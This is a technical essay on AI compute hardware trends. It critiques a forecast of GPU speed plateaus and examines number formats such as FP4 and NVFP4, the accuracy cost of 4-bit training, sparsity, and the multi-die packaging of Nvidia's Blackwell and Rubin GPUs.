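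Another problem is that the model applies a physical limit to a trend in node names. The A3 node on imec's roadmap is named for 0.3 nm, which is below the model's floor, but its gates are still 39 nm apart. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu defend the proxy because process size and the smallest dimension of a transistor have fallen together in the past. That is reasonable for fitting old data, but it gives little reason to think that shrinking will end when the names reach a particular number. Their date has some independent support, since the semiconductor industry's 2022 roadmap, which they cite, projected that the shrinking of basic dimensions would level off around 2028.

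### The forecast against later chips

AMD's MI325X reached 160 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 in October 2024, according to Epoch AI's hardware data. That is above the low end of the forecast plateau, and about three years before the earliest date the plateau was forecast to begin. AMD's MI300X had the same speed in December 2023, and the BR100, from the Chinese company Biren, is listed at 260 trillion in August 2022.

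All of these chips are well below 1,000 trillion, so they don't refute the forecast, but they do show that it left out an important source of growth. AMD assembles the MI300 series from several dies in one package, whereas Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assume that GPUs stay about the same size and say that they don't account for three-dimensional designs. At their growth rate for the fastest GPUs, a top chip would have gone from the 39 trillion of Nvidia's RTX A6000 in 2020 to about 110 trillion by October 2024. The MI325X was about 1.5 times as fast as that, and the BR100 was about four times as fast as the trend for its date.

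They considered larger dies, and estimated that ten times the area would raise speed only about threefold. They based this on Pollack's rule, an observation that a processor's speed grows with the square root of its area. But the rule is about making a single core more complex, and a GPU designer with more silicon can add cores instead. By the model's own coefficient, ten times as many cores gives about eight times the speed.

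FP32 speed has hardly changed since 2023. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, from August 2025, is listed at 80 trillion operations per second, less than the 91 trillion of its 2022 L40. The comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues implies about 160 trillion for AMD's MI355X, also from 2025, which is no more than the MI300X.

| Chip | Date | FP32 speed of the cores (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX A6000 | October 2020 | 39 |
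| Biren BR100 | August 2022 | 260 |
| Nvidia L40 | October 2022 | 91 |
| AMD MI300X | December 2023 | 160 |
| AMD MI325X | October 2024 | 160 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | August 2025 | 80 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | about 160 |

The cause of this apparent early plateau is different from the one in the forecast. Transistor counts kept rising, but Nvidia used most of the B200's extra transistors for circuits that do not add to its cores' FP32 speed. Such design choices also greatly affect double-precision (FP64) speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the MI355X at 63 times the FP64 speed of Nvidia's B300. FP32 speed was a fair measure of a GPU in 2010, but for chips designed mainly around matrix circuits, it is a poor guide to either transistor count or usefulness for AI.

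The ceiling also has to be converted from FP32 to the formats that developers use for training. 16-bit matrix circuits are on average eight times as fast as FP32 cores, which would put the plateau between 800 and 8,000 trillion FLOP/s. But the ratio is 15 on the H100 and 30 on the B200, and at 30 the top of the range would be 30,000 trillion. Blackwell Ultra already reaches 2,500 trillion, so the top of the range is about three to twelve times its speed, depending on the ratio, even assuming no growth in the silicon per package.

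Transistors in Nvidia's GPUs have also shrunk more slowly than the model assumed when it projected the old rate forward. The H100 of 2022 and the B200 of 2024 both use versions of TSMC's 5 nm generation, while on the model's trend, process size would have fallen from 4 nm to 3 nm in those two years.

### Growth in a fixed number format

Measuring many chips in the same number format removes the largest distortion in Nvidia's headline figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years both in accelerators used for AI and in the 1,948 GPUs, most of which developers seldom used for training. The AI chips were faster at any given date. Epoch AI's more recent data shows 16-bit speed growing 36% a year, which is also a doubling about every 2.3 years.

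Del Sozzo and colleagues get much faster growth from 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025.

| Source | Chips | What counts as speed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI accelerators, 2010–2023 | FP32 on general-purpose cores | about 35% |
| Epoch AI | AI accelerators | 16-bit | 36% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia GPUs | FP32, with matrix circuits from 2020 | 51% |
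| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia GPUs | 16-bit, with matrix circuits from 2017 | 62% |

The gap arises mainly because the two analyses treat matrix circuits differently. Epoch AI tracks them separately from general-purpose cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the speed of the matrix circuits for any chip that has them, because they argue that the two kinds of circuit compete for the same space. They also use FP32 speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware. Their 62% therefore includes the one-time gains from moving to 16 bits and to matrix circuits, spread over 18 years.

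Their figure is better for measuring the speed that a developer could buy, but 36% is closer to what transistors contributed. On a log scale, 36% is about 64% of the faster rate. The remaining third or so is only a rough estimate of what matrix circuits and the switch to 16 bits added, because the samples differ so much. Even the 36% may be a little high, because Epoch AI's ordinary 16-bit column lists the H100 at 130 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of its cores, but the B200 at 2,200 trillion, the speed of its matrix circuits.

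Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, but launch prices rose 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew 41% a year. Epoch AI's comparable figure is 30%. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their calculation.

These rates don't measure the effect of smaller transistors alone, because larger dies, higher power and faster clocks also contribute. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth will continue at the pace they measured, because shorter number formats and multiple dies may soon bring diminishing returns.

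### Transistor counts and density

Sun and colleagues looked at transistors more directly, using data on 4,031 processors, including 1,929 GPUs. They compared transistor density only among GPUs made by TSMC, because manufacturers measure process size differently. Within one process size, density varied little, even between AMD and Nvidia, so the designer evidently had little influence over it. This supports treating density as the manufacturer's contribution. They also found that shrinking transistors alone could not keep transistor counts on the path of Moore's law, and that the largest dies had grown to make up part of the difference.

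The other factor was power, which rose from about 150 watts to 300 in flagship GPUs. Sun and colleagues thought that air and water cooling were close to their limits at 300 watts, but the B300 draws 1,100. Sun and colleagues were more accurate about packaging, and in 2019 called GPUs made of several dies a "natural solution" to the poor manufacturing yield of large dies. The Epoch AI model left out this source of growth three years later.

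Newer data on transistor counts so far covers only CPUs. In October 2026, Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, showed the first results from a processor database that he and colleagues at MIT have been building. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) plots the average number of transistors per CPU from 1975 to 2025 against a doubling every two years and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". GPUs need not follow the same path, since their makers have been more willing to pay for large dies and packages. From the K20X to the B200, transistors per GPU doubled about every 2.3 years, but transistor density doubled only about every 3.4 years.

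Koomey planned the official release, including GPUs, for November 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues intend to publish their 102 GPUs through the same database. Their data includes transistor counts and die areas for most of the chips, which would allow a split between density and area like the one above without relying on node names. The data has no die area for the B300, because Nvidia now publishes less about its designs.

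## Shorter numbers and matrix instructions

Dally credits about 70% of the gain from the K20X to the B200, on a log scale, to shorter number formats and matrix instructions. Both allow more arithmetic per transistor and per joule without making the transistor smaller. The gains from both are limited, because a number needs at least one bit and an instruction's overhead can't fall below zero.

### What the bits in a number do

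A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the size, and the mantissa bits hold the digits, so that

value = ±1.mantissa × 2^exponent.

For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2². The FP8 format in the table below has three mantissa bits, enough to hold .625 exactly. FP4 has one mantissa bit, which can hold only .0 or .5, so 6.5 is rounded to 1.5 × 2², or 6. The exponent bits determine the range. This version of FP8 goes up to 448, while FP4 stops at 6. Its only values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

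When a circuit multiplies two such numbers, it adds the exponents, which takes little circuitry, and multiplies the mantissas as in long multiplication, each bit of one by each bit of the other. With its leading 1, an FP32 mantissa has 24 bits, so the circuit forms 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products and adds them up. An FP16 mantissa has 11 bits and needs 121 products, 4.8 times fewer. The circuit areas differ by nearly the same factor. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) lists 7,700 square micrometres for an FP32 multiplier and 1,640 for an FP16 one in a 45 nm process, a ratio of 4.7.

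The table also includes BF16, the usual format for training large models in recent years. It keeps FP32's range but drops most of its digits of precision.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | One-bit products per multiplication | Reduction from FP32 | Bytes per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 576 | 1× | 4 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 121 | 4.8× | 2 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 64 | 9× | 2 |
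| FP8 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 36× | 1 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 144× | 0.5 |

A chip gains far less than 144-fold from FP4. Adders shrink more slowly than multipliers (Dally's FP16 adder is a third the size of his FP32 one), and Nvidia's matrix circuits add products in higher precision whatever the input format. Memory traffic, which often matters more than the multiplier, falls only in proportion to the total number of bits. In Dally's list, reading a 32-bit number from off-chip memory uses 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much energy as an FP32 multiplication.

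Halving the number of bits already brings a smaller gain than it used to. Dally credits the move from 32 bits to 8 with a 16× gain, or fourfold per halving, as the square rule predicts, but the move from 8 bits to 4 with only 2×. On the later B300, FP4 runs three times as fast as FP8, according to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), so a designer can still favour FP4, presumably by giving it more of the chip.

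### One instruction, many multiplications

Matrix instructions save energy because an instruction's overhead is the same however much arithmetic the instruction does. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules on a 45 nm process. A 16-bit multiply-and-add needs only 1.5 picojoules of arithmetic (1.1 for the multiplication and 0.4 for the addition), so a processor that issues a separate instruction for each one uses 95% of this energy for overhead.

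Nvidia addressed this by making each instruction do more arithmetic. Its dot-product instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds up the results. A matrix instruction that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices performs 64 multiply-and-adds on only 32 input numbers, because each number is used in four multiplications.

| Instruction | Multiply-and-adds | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Total per multiply-and-add (pJ) |
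|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 16-bit | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 2,000% | 31.5 |
| Dot product, 16-bit | 4 | 6 | 30 | 500% | 9.0 |
| Matrix, 16-bit | 64 | 110 | 30 | 27% | 2.2 |
| Matrix, 8-bit integer | – | 160 | 30 | 19% | – |

Dally's slides put the overhead of the two matrix instructions at 22% and 16%. These are roughly its shares of the total energy (30 out of 140 picojoules and 30 out of 190), whereas his 2,000% and 500% compare the overhead with the arithmetic alone. Eliminating the overhead of the 8-bit matrix instruction would therefore cut its energy from 190 picojoules to 160, and the same power would run 1.19 times as many operations, not 1.16. With the 11% that Dally gave in Singapore for current GPUs, the remaining gain is about 1.1× whichever way the 11% is measured.

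The flat 30 picojoules is a simplification, because fetching 32 numbers takes more energy than fetching three. The energies also differ between 45 nm and 4 nm chips. Neither correction would allow another saving close to the 14-fold one that matrix instructions have already delivered.

### Fitting a model into four bits

The numbers in a language model vary in size far more than FP4's range allows, so a chip stores them in small blocks that share a scale. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 numbers has an 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix has another scale in FP32. The older MXFP4 format uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales.

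If the largest number in a block is 9, NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.5, which turns 9 into 6, the largest FP4 value. A 4.2 in the same block becomes 2.8, rounds to 3 and decodes to 4.5. MXFP4 has to round the scale up to 2, so 9 becomes 4.5, rounds to 4 and decodes to 8, an 11% error on the block's largest number. Storing the scales adds half a bit per number in NVFP4 and a quarter of a bit in MXFP4.

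Training a model in four bits is harder than running a finished one, because errors can build up over trillions of tokens. Nvidia's 2025 method adds several safeguards. It keeps about 15% of the layers in BF16, mainly the last ones, because training diverged when Nvidia put every layer in FP4. It rounds gradients (the signals that tell training how to adjust the weights) at random, so that 2.25 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, which averages to 2.25. It also scales weights in 16 × 16 tiles so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.

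The remaining safeguard deals with outliers. If one number in a block is 60 and the rest are around 2, the scale has to be 10, so every 2 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Nvidia therefore applies a Hadamard transform, which spreads the outlier across the block by replacing 16 numbers with sums and differences of all of them. Applying the same transform to both matrices leaves their product unchanged.

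### What 4-bit training costs in accuracy

Nvidia tested this method by training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher.

The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (62.58 and 62.62). The NVFP4 model did better than the FP8 model on grade-school mathematics (92.3 against 89.1) and worse on the two coding tests (an average of 56.7 against 59.5). Nvidia suspects noise in the coding result. The comparison doesn't measure any accuracy lost by using FP8 instead of BF16.

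The choice of 4-bit format also matters. When Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model, so a developer using MXFP4 would record that much more training compute for the same result.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, combined the best parts of several published methods and compared the result with BF16 over a trillion tokens. The loss gap was just under 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and just under 0.81% for a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. These gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 method.

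These gaps hardly show up in benchmarks. Agrusa and colleagues compared the two 4-bit methods on twelve benchmark measures, and the better method's lead exceeded the noise on only two. However, they still needed the BF16 layers, because the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used NVFP4. They also found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better early on.

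The largest runs are Nvidia's own. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, that Nvidia trained in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. Towards the end of training, 7% of its parameters had gradients of exactly zero. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16, and switching back to BF16 returned the count to normal. FP4 probably rounds small gradients to zero, so some of the model's weights stop learning sooner.

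*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters (55 billion active), which Nvidia trained on 20 trillion tokens with the 2025 method. At three points, Nvidia copied the model, continued training the copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. The average gap was below 0.4%, less than Nvidia had seen on smaller models.

| Test | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
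|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% at the end |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | BF16, from copies | under 0.4% on average |

The gap for the largest model is the least certain, because the BF16 copies started from weights already trained in NVFP4. They ran for less than 1% of the full training length, too short to show all the damage that might have accumulated.

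Nemotron 3 Ultra also diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a time-saving change unrelated to FP4: adding up some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. BF16 has seven mantissa bits, so adding a number smaller than about 1/500 of the running total leaves the total unchanged, and small but necessary contributions disappeared. Going back to FP32 fixed it. Nvidia never found the cause of the second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 didn't stop it, but lowering the learning rate earlier did, and Nvidia shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

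### What it gains in speed

In NVFP4, Blackwell GPUs peak at four times their BF16 speed on the B200 and six times on the B300. Layers that stay in BF16 remove much of this gain. If 15% of the multiplications stay at the old speed and the rest run four times as fast, the total time falls to 0.15 + 0.85/4 = 0.36 of what it was, a speed-up of 2.8×. If the rest run six times as fast, the speed-up is 3.4×.

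Measured gains are even smaller. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on Blackwell GPUs in several ways.

| Method | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed-up | Loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1× | – |
| NVFP4, Nvidia's software | 27,600 | 1.47× | 1.34% |
| The same with four final blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44× | 0.87% |
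| MXFP4, Hu's software | 37,200 | 1.98× | 2.11% |

Hu's fastest version reached 37,900 tokens per second, or 2.02× BF16. Much of the potential speedup is lost to work around the multiplications, such as finding the scales, packing the numbers and reading them back from memory. According to Hu, the MXFP4 run reached 86% of the GPU's BF16 peak, so the BF16 run must have reached about 44%. Since the FP4 peak is at least four times as high, the MXFP4 run used no more than about 22% of it. The shorter format therefore cut utilization at least in half, which a comparison of datasheets would not show. Hu's runs covered up to 160 billion tokens, which is short by the standard of Agrusa and colleagues, so the loss figures are less reliable than the speeds.

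Better software and less cautious methods could recover part of this. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), dropping the Hadamard transform and putting all 112 eligible layers in FP4 instead of 96 raised the speed of an 8-billion-parameter model by 21%. The measurement excluded communication between GPUs, and the method needs a block scale with a wider range than Blackwell's native NVFP4 provides.

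The pattern is similar for inference. In *ReQAT* (2026), a B200 produced text up to 3.13 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, but only 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast when both versions of the model fitted in memory. The rest of the gain came from serving more users at once, which was possible because the smaller numbers took up less memory.

The loss gap reduces the value of these speed-ups. In Nvidia's comparison of formats, making up one percentage point of loss took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing a 1.5% gap would take about 60% more tokens, which would cancel the 1.47× speed-up from Nvidia's software. Closing the 0.4% gap on Nemotron 3 Ultra would take about 13% more. This crude estimate comes from one small model and is probably too pessimistic, since Nvidia found that switching to BF16 for the final phase of training narrows the gap.

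### Precision and model scale

Some theory predicts that larger models tolerate short numbers better. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) proposes that training in lower precision acts like reducing the number of parameters, so a developer can make up for the loss with a bigger model. The paper's fitted formulas suggest that for larger models, lower precision may be the best use of a given amount of compute.

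Kumar and colleagues found that converting a trained model to fewer bits does more damage the more data the model was trained on, and that past some point extra training data makes the converted model worse. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds a similar limit for models trained in low precision from the start, and the limit is higher for larger models, more bits and smaller blocks. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) cites a third study in which fully trained models lost more from conversion than larger or undertrained ones did. A plausible reason is that a model trained on many tokens per parameter stores more information in each weight, so rounding does more harm.

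Nvidia's results loosely fit this. The 12-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter and had the largest gap, while Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on 36 and had the smallest. But the mixture-of-experts model that Agrusa and colleagues tested was trained on only about 32, and its gap under the same 2025 method was about 1.2%, three times that of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Either larger models have smaller gaps even at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, or the copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra understated its gap.

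Larger scale can also make low-precision training less stable. Small models on short runs can train with every layer in 4 bits, but a longer run of an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a theoretical paper on a much simpler kind of model, describes the understanding of low-precision scaling as "predominantly empirical". A developer planning a run ten times the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra can't yet calculate whether training in 4 bits will remain stable.

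### How long a new format takes to spread

Developers adopt new number formats slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of new models and became the default within five years. If FP8 follows the same path, it could be the standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training would come later.

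Frontier models may adopt shorter formats sooner. Epoch AI could identify the format of only 272 of 837 notable models, partly because developers of leading models have stopped publishing this detail. Early adopters of past formats also tended to be among the models with the most training compute. By September 2025, Nvidia was describing FP8 training as widely adopted. Nvidia itself now trains Nemotron models in four bits, so at least one large developer has made that change, although Nvidia has an unusual interest in showing that its newest circuits work.

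Switching from BF16 to FP4 quadruples peak speed on the B200, which equals about one year of growth in training compute at 4.2-fold a year. The doubling that Hu measured equals about half a year of growth. If developers make the switch over four years, it would supply between an eighth and a quarter of the growth in those years, on a log scale, and nothing afterwards.

### Below four bits

Four-bit number formats can be halved in length only twice more, to two bits and then one. If each halving doubled speed, speed would rise another fourfold, but the real gain would probably be smaller. An FP4 multiplier already forms only four one-bit products, so most of the remaining work is adding, scaling and moving data, and two-bit numbers do little to shrink the adders.

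Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. *QuEST* (2025), a method for training with very short numbers, trained stably with single-bit weights and activations (the values passed between layers). But on the best trade-offs in the paper, 4 bits did slightly better than 3 and consistently better than any longer format. Going below 4 bits apparently requires a model so much bigger that the savings disappear. Part of this evidence comes from models of 30 to 100 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models, so the best length for a large model could be lower.

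Dally has suggested storing a number's logarithm to get more accuracy from the same number of bits. Multiplying two numbers then means adding two short logarithms, which is much easier to do in hardware. His 4-bit logarithmic format has a maximum rounding error of 9%, compared with 33% for 4-bit integers and about 20% for FP4 over most of its range. But adding numbers stored as logarithms is awkward, and matrix multiplication needs as many additions as multiplications. Nvidia's Blackwell matrix circuits don't support a short logarithmic format.

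### Sparsity and the further tenfold

In 2024 Dally expected another tenfold gain in efficiency from "better sparsity, number representation, data movement", but gave no breakdown or date. The gain could come, for example, from 2× for a shorter or better number format, 2× for more sparsity and 2.5× for more efficient data movement, though each of these is open to doubt.

Sparsity relies on pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. If only a quarter or a tenth of the weights remain, the chip in principle needs only that fraction of the multiplications. But it also has to find the remaining weights, match each one with its input and spread them evenly over its multipliers, which can use more energy than skipping the other multiplications saves.

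Nvidia's GPUs avoid most of this with their fixed two-in-four pattern, which requires the same amount of work for every group of weights but limits the gain to 2×. Dally's factor for sparsity has been 2× since the A100 introduced the feature in 2020. He wrote in 2022 that it is "surprisingly difficult" to get a real energy saving from sparsity, and that two research chips built for irregular sparsity had shown only marginal gains for the whole system. He still thought much more was possible, especially from skipping zeros in the activations as well as the weights. Little of this would help training, where sparsity is hard to maintain.

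Reducing the energy used to move data has the strongest case. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 640 picojoules from off-chip memory, 50 from a large on-chip memory and 5 from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits. A design that reuses each number more often after fetching it can therefore save a lot of energy. In one Nvidia study of an image classifier, arranging the work to allow more reuse improved energy efficiency by 43%. Dally also cites a communication circuit from 2016 that uses a quarter of the usual energy to send data across a chip. Such savings apply to both training and inference and don't reduce accuracy, but they affect only part of the chip's energy use.

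A test chip that Dally presented in 2024 suggests how much more efficient chips could become on current processes. It computes with 4-bit integers, uses TSMC's 5 nm process and performs 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt when half of its inputs are zero. The 1,000-watt B200, made on a process of the same generation, reaches 18 trillion with sparse FP4, about a fifth as much. But the test chip covers only 0.15 square millimetres and doesn't have to load data from off-chip memory at close to a GPU's rate.

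It also reaches that efficiency only at the bottom of its voltage range. If its clock then runs at the 152 MHz minimum, it performs about 2 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, compared with nearly 6 trillion for the B200 in dense FP4. A GPU built that way would need about three times the silicon for the same speed. Even if Dally achieves the full tenfold gain and all of it turns into speed, that would equal about 1.6 years of growth in training compute at the rate since 2018.

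## Blackwell and Rubin: more silicon in each package

Shorter numbers get more arithmetic out of each transistor. A designer can also add transistors without shrinking them, by putting more silicon into each package. Nvidia did this with the B200 of 2024, the first GPU of its Blackwell generation. Its predecessor, the H100 of 2022, has one die on TSMC's 4N process. The B200 has two dies on 4NP, a refinement of 4N, so comparing the two GPUs nearly isolates the effect of extra silicon. Nvidia did the opposite with Rubin, the generation now in production, keeping two dies of about the same size but moving them to a 3 nm process.

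### Three generations in the same formats

The table's speed and memory figures for Rubin come from Nvidia, and Rubin's transistor count and power come from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Nvidia hasn't published the area of Rubin's dies. Chu and colleagues call them reticle-sized, so the area given here is an assumption based on the B200. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s, without sparsity.

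| | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 4N | 4NP | 3 nm |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 814 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 (assumed) |
| Transistors (billions) | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Maximum power (W) | 700 | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 192 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Speed, 16-bit | 990 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Speed, FP8 | 1,980 | 4,500 | 17,500 |

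Dividing by area and by power gives a different picture of progress.

| | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per mm² | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 1.4 | 2.25 | 1.7 |
| FP8 speed per mm² | 2.4 | 2.8 | 10.9 |
| FP8 speed per watt | 2.8 | 4.5 | 7.6 |

From the H100 to the B200, speed per package rose 2.27-fold in both formats, but speed per square millimetre rose only about 1.16-fold. The two steps differed in how much area, density and speed per transistor each contributed.

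| Factor | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin, 16-bit | B200 to Rubin, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 1.97× | 1× | 1× |
| Transistor density | 1.32× | 1.62× | 1.62× |
| Speed per transistor | 0.87× | 1.10× | 2.41× |
| Product | 2.27× | 1.78× | 3.89× |

Extra silicon has a log share of 82% in the step to the B200 and zero in the step to Rubin. Density rose by about a third between 4N and 4NP, a large gain for a refinement of an existing process. Part of the rise probably came from a different mix of circuits, since memory cells pack more tightly than logic, so density does not measure manufacturing improvements alone.

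The B200 also performs 1.6 times as many operations per watt as the H100, again with almost the same process. Each of its dies may draw up to 500 watts, compared with 700 for the H100's single die. Horowitz and colleagues explained that two slower circuits use less energy than one fast circuit doing the same work, so a designer with more silicon can use some of it to improve efficiency.

Rubin's gains depend heavily on the number format. Chu and colleagues find a 3.5-fold gain over the 1,200-watt B200 in dense FP4 and FP8, which they attribute to three changes. Nvidia raised the number of processor blocks from 160 to 224 (1.4×), doubled the width of the matrix circuits (2×) and raised the clock from 1.90 to 2.38 GHz (1.25×). It doubled the width only for FP4 and FP8, so 16-bit speed rose just 1.6-fold over the same B200, the same increase as in the number of transistors. Developers who still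 train in BF16 therefore get little more from Rubin than the denser process provides.

At full power, Rubin is less efficient than the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia also offers an 1,800-watt setting, and Chu and colleagues report that going from 1,800 to 2,300 watts raises a rack's power by 20% and its performance by much less. At 1,800 watts, Rubin should therefore deliver between 1.9 and 2.2 trillion FLOP/s per watt in 16-bit arithmetic, still no better than the B200's 2.25. Clock speed explains part of Rubin's lower efficiency, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage.

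Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion FP4 FLOP/s for Rubin with sparsity and 35,000 trillion without it. The larger figure relies on skipping zeros wherever they occur in the data. This method replaces a fixed two-in-four sparsity pattern, which Chu and colleagues say programmers "basically ignored" because it hurt accuracy. Rubin's speed-up varies with the model, and many engineers doubt that it will approach the advertised peak.

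Nvidia has changed what it counts as a GPU. In 2025 it counted each compute die as one and called its coming rack of 72 Rubin packages the NVL144. That December it went back to counting packages and renamed the rack the NVL72. If each die counts as a GPU, 16-bit speed per GPU rose only 14% from the H100 to the B200.

### How several dies work as one

On an ordinary circuit board, a processor sits centimetres away from its memory, and the wires between them are thick and few. Sending data through them quickly takes strong signals and a lot of energy. Advanced packaging puts the chips on an interposer, a thin layer with thousands of much finer wires. The dies and the memory sit side by side on it, a fraction of a millimetre apart, and microscopic solder bumps connect them to its wires.

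An interposer can be a single slab of silicon, but large slabs are expensive and fragile. For Rubin, Nvidia uses TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*. Most of the interposer in CoWoS-L is a cheaper organic material, with small silicon bridges only where neighbouring chips need dense wiring.

The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which the manufacturer stacks several memory dies and runs vertical connections through them. Its speed comes mainly from the number of wires. Each HBM4 stack on a Rubin package has 2,048 data wires, twice as many as the stacks on a B200. With eight stacks and 10.8 billion bits per second on each wire, the total is

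8 × 2,048 × 10.8 billion ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 22 TB/s.

This many wires are practical only over very short distances, so memory this fast needs advanced packaging even when the processor has just one die.

The two dies of a B200 exchange data at 10 TB/s (5 TB/s in each direction), compared with only 1.8 TB/s between separate Blackwell GPUs in the same rack. Each die's half of the memory supplies 4 TB/s, so either die can read from the other's half at full speed. Software can therefore treat the B200 as one processor, whereas a programmer using two H100s has to divide the work and manage the traffic between them.

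### What limits the size of a package

Manufacturers join dies instead of making them larger because of defects. Suppose a process leaves an average of one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, scattered at random. About 45% of 800 mm² dies would have no defects, compared with only 20% of 1,600 mm² dies, if a lithography machine could print one that large. Including the area lost to defective dies, two good small dies would take about 3,600 mm² of wafer on average, and one good large die about 7,900 mm². In practice designers also build spare parts into a die and switch off the faulty ones. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia prints 91 cores on its Vera processor, Rubin's companion chip, and sells it with 88.

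Assembling the package can also ruin chips. Nvidia counts twelve chips in a Rubin package, which matches two compute dies, two smaller dies for connections outside the package and eight memory stacks. If the manufacturer attached each one successfully 99% of the time, 11% of packages would fail, and each failure could waste good dies and expensive memory.

Large packages also bend, because silicon, solder and organic material expand by different amounts as they heat up. The stress can break connections. Blackwell's lid was enough to keep its package flat, but for Rubin Nvidia added a stiffener and split the lid in two.

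Heat is the tighter limit for now. At full power, the H100 gives off about 0.9 watts per square millimetre of silicon and the B200 about 0.6, but Rubin gives off about 1.4. To carry that heat away, Nvidia puts liquid metal between Rubin's lid and the cooling plate, and coats the lid with gold to stop the metal from corroding it. Doubling the silicon in a package doubles the heat that has to be removed from nearly the same spot, unless each die uses less power.

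Supply matters too, especially for memory. Nvidia first advertised 13 TB/s for Rubin in 2025 and later asked its suppliers for much faster HBM4 to match a competing AMD chip. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the new target as 22 TB/s. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues reported that memory makers were struggling to reach it and expected early shipments to be closer to 20 TB/s. Nvidia now lists 19.2 TB/s, about 13% below the target but still 2.4 times the B200's bandwidth.

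### Wafer-scale chips

The American company Cerebras makes one chip from a whole wafer instead of cutting the wafer into dies. Its Wafer Scale Engine 3 covers about 46,000 square millimetres, 57 times the area of a Blackwell die, according to sgopaluni's *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*. The lithography machine still prints the wafer one field at a time, and the manufacturer then adds wires across the gaps where a saw would normally cut.

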